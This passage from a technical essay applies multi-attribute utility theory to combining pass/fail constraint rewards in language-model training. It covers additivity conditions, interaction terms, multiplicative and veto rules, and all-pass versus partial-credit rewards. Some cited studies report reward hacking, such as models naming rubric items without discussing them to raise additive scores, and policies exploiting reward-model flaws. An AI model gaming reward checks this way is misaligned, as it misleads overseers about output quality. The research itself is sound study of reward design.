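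Any sum satisfies preferential independence, since the terms for the fixed attributes are the same on both sides of a comparison and cancel. The harder question is whether independence guarantees a sum. Gerard Debreu, in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1960), proved that it does under certain assumptions. The preference must be complete, transitive and continuous, each attribute must vary without gaps, and at least three attributes must matter, in the sense that changing one of them alone sometimes makes an outcome better or worse. If every set of attributes is then preferentially independent of the rest, there are functions $v_k$, one per attribute, such that

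$$x \succeq y \iff \sum_{k} v_k(x_k) \ge \sum_{k} v_k(y_k).$$

Ten attributes have 1,022 subsets, leaving out the empty set and the full one, so checking every subset would be tedious. A theorem that W. M. Gorman published in 1968, which also assumes continuity, reduces the number of checks. As Keeney restates it, if two sets overlap, neither contains the other, and each is preferentially independent of the remaining attributes, then the same independence holds for their union, their intersection, the part of each set that lies outside the other, and those two parts combined. A designer with ten attributes can therefore check only nine pairs, the first attribute with the second, the second with the third and so on, and the independence of the other subsets follows from the theorem.

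The way the functions are constructed shows why continuity is assumed. Suppose a designer cares about a program's running time, memory use and cost. The designer takes a saving of memory from 2 GB to 1 GB as the unit and, starting from a running time of 1 second, finds the longer running time that would exactly cancel the saving. If that is 1.5 seconds, the designer repeats the step from 1.5 seconds with the same memory saving, and so on. Each slowdown is worth one unit, so the running times work like the marks on a ruler, and a smaller memory saving gives a finer ruler. Preferential independence keeps the marks in place when the cost changes. But the method also needs an exactly compensating running time to exist at every step. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, call this requirement *solvability* and state a version of the theorem that uses it in place of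 continuity. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, argues that this version is preferable to the more customary one based on continuity.

With only two attributes, preferential independence is not enough to justify adding, even if both vary continuously. Bergstrom shows this with the utility $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2^2$. For non-negative amounts, more of either attribute is always better, so each is preferentially independent of the other. The outcomes (1, 1) and (3, 0) both have utility 3, and (3, 2) and (8, 1) both have utility 17. If a sum represented these preferences, adding the equations for the two ties and cancelling the common terms would give a tie between (1, 2) and (8, 0), but their utilities are 7 and 8. Two attributes therefore need an extra condition, *double cancellation*, which requires such combinations of preferences to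 be consistent. A third relevant attribute makes this condition unnecessary only if the attributes vary without gaps.

### Pass/fail constraints can break the theorem

A constraint that a response either meets or fails has no intermediate levels from which to construct a scale. Debreu's theorem therefore doesn't cover verdict vectors, and its conclusion is false for some of them.

Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, identifies each list of pass/fail results with the set of items that have a 1. Preferential independence then takes a simple form. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are sets of constraints, and $C$ shares no member with $A$ or $B$, then

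$$A \succ B \iff A \cup C \succ B \cup C.$$

If meeting constraints 4 and 5 is better than meeting constraint 2, it must still be better when the response also meets constraint 1. Bruno de Finetti used this axiom in 1931 for ranking events by how likely they are, and asked whether it guarantees that some assignment of probabilities fits the ranking. In 1959, Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed that it doesn't, using a strict ranking of all 32 subsets of five items. Their ranking satisfies the axiom and places every non-empty set above the empty one, but no choice of weights for the five items reproduces it when the weights in each subset are added up.

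Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, list the four comparisons that cause the trouble. Suppose a model answers four prompts, each with the same five constraints, and training changes its answers as follows:

| Prompt | Constraints met before | Constraints met after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 4, 5 | 1, 3 |
| Second | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
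| Third | 3, 4 | 2, 5 |
| Fourth | 2 | 4, 5 |

A designer with the ranking from the counterexample prefers the new answer on each of the four prompts. But across those prompts, the old and new answers both meet constraints 1 and 3 once each and constraints 2, 4 and 5 twice each, so their total reward is the same whatever the weights. A weighted sum that agreed with the designer on every prompt would give the new answers a higher total, so no such sum exists.

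The *cancellation condition* repairs the theorem by ruling out this pattern. It requires that in any list of strict preferences $A_1 \succ B_1, \dots, A_m \succ B_m$, with repetitions allowed, some constraint appears more often on one side than on the other. A strict ranking in which every non-empty set ranks above the empty one can be represented by additive weights if and only if it satisfies preferential independence and the cancellation condition for every list length $m$. With fewer than five constraints, independence alone is sufficient.

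Peter Fishburn asked how many different comparisons such a list may need. Independence rules out lists built from two or three. For five constraints, it is enough to check lists built from four different comparisons, and for $n$ constraints the largest number needed lies between $n-1$ and $n+1$. Fishburn conjectured that $n-1$ was always enough, but Conder and Slinko found a counterexample with seven constraints. In practice, a linear-programming solver can either find weights that fit the designer's stated comparisons or produce a list that cancels.

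Adding up weights does little damage in the five-constraint case. Weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 3 give equal totals to the two sets in each of the table's four pairs. A construction by Conder and Slinko then gives a ranking that breaks these ties in favour of the new answers and otherwise follows the weights. Weights of 100, 81, 60, 51 and 31 agree with this ranking on 495 of the 496 pairs of sets. Their one error, which a designer would hardly notice, is to rank constraints 2, 4 and 5 above constraints 1 and 3. Longer lists may allow larger errors, but the assumptions about risk cause problems much more often.

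### Ranking lotteries

A sum that ranks single responses correctly can still rank policies wrongly. Bergstrom points out that the function $1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ is not a sum of separate terms, but it equals $(1+x_1)(1+x_2)$, whose logarithm is such a sum. If each $x_i$ is 1 when a response passes constraint $i$ and 0 when it fails, the product is 1 for no passes, 2 for one and 4 for both. Its base-2 logarithm is the number of passes. The product and the pass count therefore rank all responses alike, and either can be used to compare single responses. But averaging them over each policy's responses can rank the policies differently.

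*Utility independence* extends preferential independence to lotteries. A set of attributes has this property if the designer's ranking of lotteries over that set does not depend on the levels at which the other attributes are fixed. It implies preferential independence, because a guaranteed outcome is a lottery with one possible result, but preferential independence does not imply it. For example, a designer might prefer a 60% chance of passing two constraints to a guarantee of passing one of them only if the response meets a third constraint, even though their ranking of guaranteed outcomes never changes. For a single pass/fail constraint the two conditions are equivalent, because lotteries can differ only in the probability of passing.

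Keeney introduced this condition in 1971, in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, where additive utility is a special case. If a set $X$ is utility independent of the remaining attributes $Y$, then

$$u(X, Y) = f(Y) + g(Y)\,h(X), \qquad g(Y) > 0.$$

The other attributes can shift, stretch or shrink the scale on which the designer values $X$, but can't reshape it. In a sum they can only shift it, because $g$ is constant. If every set of attributes is utility independent of the rest, the utility function is either a sum or a multiplicative form that the next section covers.

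A sum is justified when preferences satisfy *additive independence*. This means that preferences between lotteries depend only on the probabilities of each attribute's levels taken separately, not on how the levels occur together. In *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, Fishburn (1965) observed that most of the rating procedures he discussed relied on independence, often implicitly, although nobody had satisfactorily defined it in terms of gambles. He defined it using indifference between special pairs of gambles and proved that it leads to the additive form. Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) made such conditions a standard part of decision analysis.

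For two constraints, adding is justified if and only if the following two lotteries are equally desirable. Lottery 1 meets both constraints or neither, with even odds. Lottery 2 meets exactly one constraint, with even odds on which.

| | Lottery 1 | Lottery 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible verdict vectors | (1, 1) or (0, 0) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) |
| Chance of meeting the first constraint | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of meeting the second constraint | 0.5 | 0.5 |
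| Expected pass rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of complete success | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chance of meeting at least one | 0.5 | 1 |

A weighted sum gives lottery 1 an average of $\tfrac12(w_1 + w_2) + \tfrac12 \cdot 0$ and lottery 2 an average of $\tfrac12 w_1 + \tfrac12 w_2$. These are equal for all weights, so a designer who prefers one lottery to the other does not have additive preferences. Conversely, if the designer is indifferent and the utility of meeting neither constraint is set to zero, then $u(1,1) = u(1,0) + u(0,1)$, so the utility is additive.

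In general, the average of a weighted sum is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k w_k c_k\Big] = \sum_k w_k \Pr(c_k = 1),$$

and the right-hand side contains nothing about which constraints a response meets together. Sums are blind to correlation. A model that meets each of ten constraints on 90% of prompts might make all its mistakes on the same prompts and meet all ten on the other 90%. It might also fail a different constraint on each tenth of the prompts and never meet all ten. The expected pass rate is 0.9 either way.

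Utility independence does not rule out a preference between such lotteries. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, consider a person who assigns utility 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. Each attribute is utility independent of the other, because the person prefers a higher chance of health whether wealthy or not, and a higher chance of wealth whether healthy or not. Now compare two lotteries that both give a one-half chance of health and a one-half chance of wealth. If all four combinations are equally likely, the expected utility is 2, but if the person has an even chance of being both or neither, it is 2.5.

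Other people prefer the opposite. *Some consequences of correlation aversion in decision science* calls decision-makers *correlation averse* if they dislike a certain change that makes two attributes more correlated, such as moving from lottery 2 to lottery 1. Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, defined a form of risk aversion that exists only when there are several attributes, and showed that additive utility can't represent it. Using a curved utility function for each attribute doesn't change this, because the functions are still added together. Pass/fail constraints take only two values, so their functions have no curvature to adjust.

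### What a sum leaves out

Any function of pass/fail verdicts has an exact formula built from products of verdicts. For two constraints it is

$$u(c_1, c_2) = m_0 + m_1c_1 + m_2c_2 + m_{12}c_1c_2.$$

We can find the coefficients one at a time. The constant $m_0$ is the utility of meeting neither constraint. The coefficient $m_1$ is what meeting the first constraint alone adds, and $m_2$ is the same for the second. Whatever is still missing from the utility of meeting both goes into the last coefficient, the *interaction term*:

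$$m_{12} = u(1,1) - u(1,0) - u(0,1) + u(0,0).$$

With more constraints we carry on in the same way, first matching the utility of each single pass, then of each pair, then of each triple, until the formula is right for every verdict vector. If $S$ stands for a set of constraints, the result is

$$u(c) = \sum_{S} m_S \prod_{k \in S} c_k.$$

The empty set contributes the constant. This formula requires no assumption about the designer's preferences, because it has $2^K$ coefficients for $2^K$ verdict vectors. Additivity is the claim that every coefficient for a set of two or more constraints is zero. There are $2^K - K - 1$ such coefficients: 4 for three constraints, 26 for five and 1,013 for ten. With the all-pass reward, every coefficient is instead zero except the one for the full set.

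Taking averages shows what information each coefficient uses. The average of a product of verdicts is the probability of passing all the constraints in it, so

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = \sum_S m_S \Pr(\text{all constraints in } S \text{ pass}).$$

A sum uses the probability of passing each constraint separately. A pairwise interaction term adds the probability of passing two constraints together, which makes the objective depend on their correlation.

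For two constraints, the average utility of lottery 1 exceeds that of lottery 2 by half of $m_{12}$. If this interaction is positive, the designer wants the passes to occur together, and the constraints are *complements*. If it is negative, the designer prefers to spread the passes out, and the constraints are *substitutes*. For quantities that vary continuously, the cross-derivative of utility plays the same role. Eeckhoudt, Pagani and Peluso point out that economists have used its sign both to identify complements and substitutes and to describe attitudes to correlation.

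### Locks, backups and output that must parse

If a building has two doors that each need a lock, locking only one may deter a few burglars, but most will try the other. By contrast, a file with two backups can be restored from either one. The utilities below are invented for illustration, with 0 for meeting neither requirement and 1 for meeting both.

| Requirements | Utility of meeting exactly one | Interaction | Lottery 1 | Lottery 2 |
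|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated requests | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Locks on two doors | 0.1 | +0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Two backups of a file | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The pass rate is the right utility function only in the first row. It gives lottery 2 a value of 0.5 in every row, which is too high for a policy that always locks exactly one door and too low for one that always makes exactly one backup. It still ranks individual outcomes correctly in all three rows, because meeting both requirements is better than meeting one, and meeting one is better than meeting neither. A designer who checked the reward only by comparing pairs of finished responses would therefore miss the error.

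The tests of a single function are mostly complements, since a program that passes two out of three tests is often no more usable than one that passes none. But tests can be substitutes as evidence that the program is correct, because the designer learns little more from two tests that exercise the same line of code than from one of them. An interaction term has to reflect whether the designer cares about the listed tests themselves or the correctness they are meant to indicate.

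Preconditions differ from locks and backups because one requirement determines how much the others are worth. Suppose another program will read a model's output, so the output must be valid JSON. The designer also wants correct field names and a readable explanation. If the output is valid, correct field names matter more than the explanation. If it is invalid, the field names are useless, but a person can still read the explanation. The ranking reverses, as it does for the car and the bicycle, so no weights can work, even when outcomes are certain.

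Often a response has no value unless it parses. If there are five constraints, a response that breaks the format but meets the other four has a pass rate of 0.8, while one that parses and meets only one other constraint gets 0.4, even though the designer prefers the second. Giving the format check more weight than all the others combined would rank every valid response above every invalid one, but it would still reward a model for keeping to the word limit in output that nobody can use.

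If the other constraints add up once the output parses, the designer's utility is

$$u = c_1\Big(w_1 + \sum_{k \ge 2} w_kc_k\Big) = w_1c_1 + \sum_{k \ge 2} w_kc_1c_k,$$

where $c_1$ is the verdict on the format. Bacchus and Grove call the underlying condition *conditional additive independence*, meaning that some attributes become additively independent once others are fixed. They prove that a graph can represent all such relations for any utility function. The graph connects attributes that interact, and the utility function is then a sum with one term for each largest group of attributes that are all connected to one another. Here the graph is a star with the format check at its centre. Of the 26 possible interactions among five constraints, only four remain.

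A checker can remove even those four by recording every other constraint as failed when the output doesn't parse. The product $c_1c_k$ then equals $c_k$, and the formula becomes an ordinary weighted sum. Ruling out combinations makes the sum correct here, although Abdellaoui and Gonzales warn that the theorems on additive utility may fail when some combinations of attributes are impossible.

### Checking a constraint list

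Nobody will ask a designer 1,013 questions about ten constraints. A much shorter procedure finds most of the problems:

1. Look for preconditions. If one constraint is worthless unless the response meets another, have the checker record it as failed whenever the precondition fails.
2. For each remaining constraint, ask whether passing is always better than failing, whatever happens with the rest. Then take pairs and ask which of the two the designer would rather meet if only one is possible. If the answer depends on a third constraint, no set of weights will work.
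3. Put the utility of meeting nothing at 0 and of meeting everything at 1. For each constraint, find the utility of meeting it alone, using von Neumann and Morgenstern's comparison with a gamble between these two extremes. If preferences are additive, these utilities are the weights and add up to 1. For the two locks they add up to 0.2, and for the two backups to 1.8. A total near 1 is encouraging but doesn't prove additivity, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.
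4. Ask the two-lottery question about pairs that might interact, first with all other constraints met and then with all of them failed. For three constraints, indifference for every pair in both cases proves additivity. With more constraints, interactions can hide in the cases between, unless every set of constraints is utility independent of the rest. Abdellaoui and Gonzales note that one such indifference is then enough for the whole list.
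5. Combine constraints that interact strongly. If meeting one of two complements is worth almost nothing, replace them with a single check that requires both. If either of two substitutes is almost as good as both, replace them with a check that accepts either. In less extreme cases, keep both checks and add a term for their product.

A programmer who has no use for a partly working program would answer close to 0 in step 3 for each of the three tests of the number-reversing function, so the total would fall far short of 1. Someone who wants five unrelated formatting requests met might well answer 0.2 for each. The pass rate would then reasonably represent that person's preferences, as long as the answers to the two-lottery questions showed no strong interactions.

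## All-or-nothing and other rules that limit compensation

Decision analysts have a compromise between a weighted sum and a separate utility for every verdict vector. It uses one more number than the sum. Depending on that number, the rule may require every constraint to pass, count the passes, or accept any single pass.

### One family from any-pass to all-pass

Let $k_1$ and $k_2$ be the utilities of meeting only the first or only the second of two constraints, with 0 for neither and 1 for both. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are positive, the interaction term from the previous section can be written as $Kk_1k_2$ for some constant $K$:

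$$u = k_1c_1 + k_2c_2 + Kk_1k_2c_1c_2$$

In this section, $n$ is the number of constraints and $K$ is this constant. Multiplying the formula by $K$ and adding 1 turns it into a product, $1 + Ku = (1 + Kk_1c_1)(1 + Kk_2c_2)$. $K$ is 80 for the two door locks, where one lock alone is worth 0.1, and about −0.99 for the two backups, where one backup alone is worth 0.9.

With three or more constraints the product form is a real restriction, because the same $K$ has to fit every pair and every larger set. Keeney and Raiffa proved when it holds, and Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, restate their theorem. If every set of attributes is utility independent of the rest, then either the utility is a weighted sum, which is the case $K = 0$, or

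$$1 + Ku = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 + Kk_iu_i), \qquad 1 + K = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 + Kk_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the utility of attribute $i$ on its own scale from 0 to 1. For a pass/fail constraint, it is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The second equation sets the utility of meeting every constraint to 1. Checking every set would be laborious, but Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* gives sufficient conditions that require only as many checks as there are attributes. Each condition concerns either a trade-off between two attributes or lotteries over a single attribute.

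If the constraints are equally important, every $k_i$ has the same value $k$. Meeting all $n$ gives $1 + K = (1 + Kk)^n$, so each pass multiplies $1 + Ku$ by $(1+K)^{1/n}$. A response that meets $m$ constraints therefore has

$$u = \frac{(1+K)^{m/n} - 1}{K}.$$

For three constraints the values are:

| $K$ | One met | Two met | All three met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching −1 (any-pass) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
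| −7/8 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Approaching 0 (pass-rate) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 999 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Growing without limit (all-pass) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When $K = 7$, each pass is worth twice as much as the one before. When $K = 999$, it is worth ten times as much, and when $K = -7/8$, half as much.

Each entry can also be read as the probability in a gamble between complete success and nothing. A designer with $K = 7$ would exchange a response that meets two constraints for a 43% chance of complete success, with nothing otherwise. With $K = 999$ a 10% chance would be enough, and with $K = -7/8$ it would take 86%. This suggests choosing $K$ by asking the designer what chance of complete success would be exactly as good as two passes out of three, then finding the row that contains it.

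The sign of $K$ determines the answer to the two-lottery test. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) proves that all pairs of attributes are complements when $K$ is positive and substitutes when it is negative. So no value of $K$ fits a list that contains both the two locks and the two backups, or a list in which the other constraints are worthless unless the output parses. Such lists need separate groups, or interaction terms chosen one at a time.

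Once $K$ is positive, a policy can be better on average on every attribute and still be worse overall. Ha and Haddawy give an example with two attributes and a utility equal to the product of their scores. The first plan yields scores of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with even odds, so it averages 1/2 on each attribute. The second yields each of those outcomes a quarter of the time and (1/3, 1/3) half the time, so it averages only 5/12 on each. But the first plan's product is always zero, while the second's averages 1/18. Similarly, every test's pass rate can rise during training while the chance of passing all the tests falls. They prove that this reversal can't happen if the utility is additive, or if the attributes are statistically independent under both plans.

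### The minimum and the geometric mean

Two other rules, taking the lowest score and taking the geometric mean, are equivalent to the all-pass rule when scores are pass/fail, because a single zero makes the result zero. The rules differ only when scores are graded, as when a language model rates an answer between 0 and 1.

Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, place both rules in a family of averages. For two scores $a$ and $b$ it is

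$$M_p(a,b) = \left(\frac{a^p + b^p}{2}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean $\sqrt{ab}$, and as $p$ approaches $-\infty$ it becomes the minimum. If one answer scores 0.9 and 0.3 and another scores 0.55 and 0.5, the first has the higher ordinary average, 0.60 to 0.525. Their geometric means are almost equal, at 0.520 and 0.524, and the second has the higher minimum, 0.5 to 0.3.

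The minimum assumes that the scales are comparable, so that 0.5 for warmth is as good as 0.5 for accuracy. If a judge marks warmth harshly, warmth will be the only score that counts. The minimum also ties (0.5, 0.9) with (0.5, 0.5), although the first dominates the second, so it needs a tie-breaker. The geometric mean partly avoids both problems. Halving all the scores on one scale doesn't change the ranking, and an improvement on either objective counts as long as the other score isn't zero. But it needs a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to one scale can change the ranking. It also allows compensation, since doubling one score makes up for halving the other.

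Using the minimum as a reward means taking the lowest score within each response and then averaging over responses, and this is an ordinary scalar reward. The rule discussed earlier, which no scalar reward can represent, averages each objective over responses first and then takes the lowest average.

### Vetoes, gates and priorities

A designer who considers only some failures unacceptable can use a *veto*, which multiplies an ordinary reward by the verdicts on the corresponding constraints, so that failing any of them reduces the reward to zero. *CARE* (2026) uses this formula for constraints that guard against known ways of gaming the reward. *HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, applies it to safety-critical criteria, on the grounds that competence elsewhere cannot make up for a lethal error. If all of those criteria are met, the reward is the fraction of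 all criteria met.

The details of a veto determine which behavior it rewards. In *HealthCraft* the safety criteria also count towards the pass rate, so if three of ten criteria are safety-critical, a response that meets only those three gets 0.3. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses checks that cancel any positive preference reward when they find a known exploit in an image, but add no reward when they don't. Because the checks leave negative rewards unchanged, an attractive image with an exploit gets 0 and still scores higher than an image without one whose reward is −0.5.

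*Gating* applies the same idea to groups of criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides criteria into essential and additional ones. The reward is a weighted sum of all the scores, but it becomes zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two of them. Vetoes and gates both assume that the designer can decide in advance which criteria are essential, and that among the rest, a high score on one can acceptably make up for a low score on another.

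Under *lexicographic priority*, each objective only breaks ties left by those above it, so no gain on a lower objective can compensate for a loss on a higher one. As explained earlier, no scalar reward can represent this ordering for policies, but a weighted sum can represent it for single responses with pass/fail verdicts. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, for example, passing the first test outweighs passing the other two.

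Strict priority is also implausible when scores are continuous, because exact ties are rare and so the lower objectives would almost never matter. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) therefore lets a decision-maker ignore differences below a threshold. It treats a task with constraints as a special case in which the secondary goal counts only once all the constraints hold. Thresholds make the rule more realistic but can produce cycles. Suppose three treatments score 0.80, 0.74 and 0.68 on effectiveness, differences of up to 0.10 count as ties, and side effects get milder as effectiveness falls. The second treatment then beats the first, and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third because their difference of 0.12 is too large to ignore.

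Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, built a softer version for robots and cars. Safety comes first, then reaching the target, then comfort. They multiply each requirement's score by the scores of all higher-priority requirements, so a car that has crashed gets no credit for smooth steering, and a car halfway to its goal gets only partial credit. They use the result as a shaping signal, which provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged in the undiscounted setting. They compared it with two weighted sums, one with equal weights and one with weights that decreased with priority. On the hardest task, a two-legged robot on rough ground, 85% of test episodes were safe and reached the target, compared with 3% for each sum. On flat ground, 96% did, compared with 40% and 43% for the sums. The difference was smaller when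 a car had to follow another, and there was little or none in solo driving or landing a spacecraft. The hierarchy therefore isn't always necessary, but neither weighted sum worked on every task.

### Outranking

Every rule so far except the lexicographic one ends in a number. *Outranking* methods, which the French operations researcher Bernard Roy introduced in the 1960s under the name ELECTRE, stop at comparisons. In the simplest version, option $a$ outranks option $b$ if it passes two tests:

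- *Concordance*: the criteria on which $a$ is at least as good as $b$ carry a large enough share of the total weight.
- *No veto*: on no criterion is $b$ better than $a$ by more than that criterion's veto threshold.

If each option outranks the other, they are indifferent. If neither does, they are incomparable.

Suppose there are five equally weighted constraints and concordance requires a share of 0.7. Response A meets the first four constraints, and response B meets the first and the fifth. A is at least as good as B on four of the five constraints, a share of 0.8, so A outranks B. If failing the fifth constraint triggers a veto, A no longer outranks B. B doesn't outrank A either, because its share is only 0.4, so the two are incomparable.

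Outranking is weaker than dominance, which requires complete concordance, so it ranks more pairs, but it also tolerates small deficits. A response that misses one constraint out of five can outrank one that misses none, because a share of 0.8 is enough if the missed constraint has no veto. A response that misses two can outrank one that misses only one of those two. But the response that misses two doesn't outrank the one that misses none, so outranking isn't transitive and no single score can reproduce it. The designer has to choose a concordance level and veto thresholds as well as the weights.

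### Adding logarithms to get "and"

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a sum can behave like a conjunction if the scores are logarithms of probabilities. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, used this to combine reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Such models learn from pairwise comparisons, so only differences between their outputs have a meaning. Wang and colleagues chose a reference response for each prompt and called a response good on property $i$ if people would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that is the sigmoid $\sigma$ of the difference in reward. The combined reward is

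$$u(x,y) = \sum_{i} \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

This equals the log-probability that the response is good on every property, if the judgements are independent given the prompt and the response. Wang and colleagues need this assumption because separate reward models contain no information about how judgements on different properties of the same response are related. The assumption still allows helpfulness and harmlessness to be correlated across responses.

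The reward uses a logarithm because training includes a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward / penalty strength). At a penalty strength of 1, exponentiating the log-probability gives back the probability, so the trained model samples from its original responses as if it had kept only those that are good on everything.

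Wang and colleagues compare a response that has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties with one that has a 45% chance on one property and 99% on the other. The raw rewards add up to the same total for both responses, so training on them leaves the responses' relative probability unchanged. The first response has an 81% chance of being good on both properties and the second about 45%, so training on the transformed reward raises the first response's relative probability by a factor of about 1.8. The transformation also reduces the gain from improving a response that is already very good. Raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes it ten times as probable under the raw reward, but only 1.01 times as probable under the transformed one.

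In their experiments, a small PaLM 2 model learned from the two reward models, and a response counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The baseline was a weighted sum of raw rewards, using the best of nine weightings. The transformed sum won more often at every distance from the starting model, and the raw sum got worse when training moved the model far away. Part of the gain came from less exploitation of the reward models' flaws. But the transformed sum also did better when the method only picked the best of several samples, which leaves little room for exploitation, so the "and" seems to help separately. Because the definition of a win already required both properties, the comparison couldn't show whether users want that requirement.

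The method suits uncertain judgements better than pass-or-fail ones, because a checker that gives a failed constraint a probability of zero produces a reward of minus infinity. The designer would have to replace the zero with some small probability, and that choice would set the size of the penalty.

### Choosing training pairs by the weaker objective

Tu and colleagues applied the minimum to the choice of training examples and left the learning algorithm alone. They worked on dialogue, with one score for practical progress and one for emotional quality, both from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters acting as judge. For each turn of a conversation:

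1. The model writes eight candidate replies.
2. The judge gives each candidate both scores.
3. The candidate with the highest minimum becomes the preferred reply and the one with the lowest minimum becomes the rejected reply, with ties broken by the sum.
4. If the two minimums differ by less than 0.25, the method discards the turn.
5. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model, makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

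On 406 turns from held-out emotional-support conversations, practical progress rose from 0.53 for a model that had only imitated human supporters to 0.72, and emotional quality rose from 0.47 to 0.71. The average of the lower of the two scores rose from 0.37 to 0.64. In price negotiations, the average lower score rose from 0.583 for the untrained model to 0.657.

The advantage was less stable over whole conversations. In emotional support, the advantage over the imitation model lasted through ten turns but fell from 0.235 at the opening to 0.145 over the full conversation. The untrained model, which was warm but slow to offer help, caught up by the fifth turn. In negotiations, the advantage shrank from 0.077 on the first turn to 0.001 over eight turns. Tu and colleagues conclude that the method helps for as long as the starting model remains unbalanced.

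These results don't establish that the minimum is better than the sum, because no run selected pairs by the sum. Both scores improved, but picking the best of eight by almost any sensible rule might also have improved them. Tu and colleagues describe the rejected reply as the most lopsided, but a reply with scores of 0.1 and 0.1 has a lower minimum than one with 0.9 and 0.2. Many pairs may therefore have contrasted good replies with bad ones, and a sum would have chosen similar pairs. The judge that selected the training data also scored the results.

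### When partial success is worth nothing

The all-pass rule is the right utility function if the user gets nothing from partial success. This is nearly true of code that must run, a form that an office will reject if any field is wrong, and a proof with several steps. The gamble from the table tests whether the rule fits, by asking if the user would give up a response that meets all constraints but one for a small chance of a complete one.

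Adding up criteria that should be met jointly can reward worse answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. When the reward was a weighted sum, the score on criteria of the kind used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The incentive was visible before training, when inserting the name of a relevant item without discussing it raised the additive reward by 7.3 points and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

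Sorting the same criteria into a few groups, and counting a group only if all its criteria held, gave 34.9 on the physicians' criteria. With rewritten groups, rewarding partial success did about as well as requiring every criterion to hold (36.3 against 36.8). Having the judge score the original list as a whole gave a similar result (36.7). The damage therefore seems to come from rewarding each criterion separately, and requiring all criteria to hold is only one way to avoid that. Under all of these rewards, the model still scored below the 54.1 it had before training.

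One of the three main complaints about conjunction is that failing a single faulty or trivial check can lose a response the whole reward. Yu and colleagues trained a checking model that agreed with reference labels on 95.0% of individual criteria. Responses had about three criteria each, and the model got every criterion right on only 87.3% of them. If a perfect response faces twenty checks and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it, the response earns the all-pass reward only 36% of the time, even though its average pass rate is 95%. The remedy is to withhold the whole reward only when a response fails a check that is both reliable and important, and to add up the scores from the other checks. This fully answers the complaint about trivial checks, but it helps with faulty ones only if someone can identify them.

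Long lists of constraints also make complete success too rare to learn from. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently, meets ten together 35% of the time and thirty together 4% of the time. For a user who needs all thirty, 4% correctly measures how useful the model is, so the problem is with the learning signal rather than the utility function. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training, recommends beginning with worked examples, partial credit or easier tasks if the model hardly ever earns the all-or-nothing reward.

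A large but finite $K$ is another possible remedy, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. With $K = 999$ and no correct program in the group, programs A, B and C get tiny rewards but the same advantages as under the pass-rate reward. If a correct program is added to the group, program A's advantage falls to −0.43, whereas under the pass-rate reward it would stay positive. Partial success is therefore rewarded only when no program in the group is fully correct. Program B, the only one of the three to pass the third test, still scores no higher than C, because with equal constraints the formula depends only on how many a response meets.

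The last objection to an all-pass reward is that constraints may conflict, in which case no response earns anything. Berducci and colleagues describe a car that must stay above a minimum speed and below a maximum steering angle. On a sharp enough bend, it can't do both without hitting the wall. An all-pass reward would be zero for every way of driving, and the designer would learn only that something was wrong. A weighted sum would allow training to continue, but the car might learn to resolve the conflict by hitting the wall. If the user still wants the car to get round the bend, partial success has some value, and the designer has to decide which constraint the car may break. Berducci and colleagues do this by ranking comfort below safety. For written prompts, a designer can look for conflicts before training by checking whether any reference answer meets every constraint.

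## Partial credit against all-or-nothing in training

The reward that matches a goal most exactly can be hard to learn from. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives an extreme example. It scored 6,000 answers to medical questions against lists of criteria, in GRPO groups of six. Only 21 answers received a nonzero reward under the all-pass rule, so at most 21 of the 1,000 groups could produce an update. One answer with a partial score of 0.92 received zero. A hybrid reward that included partial credit was above zero for 62.2% of answers.

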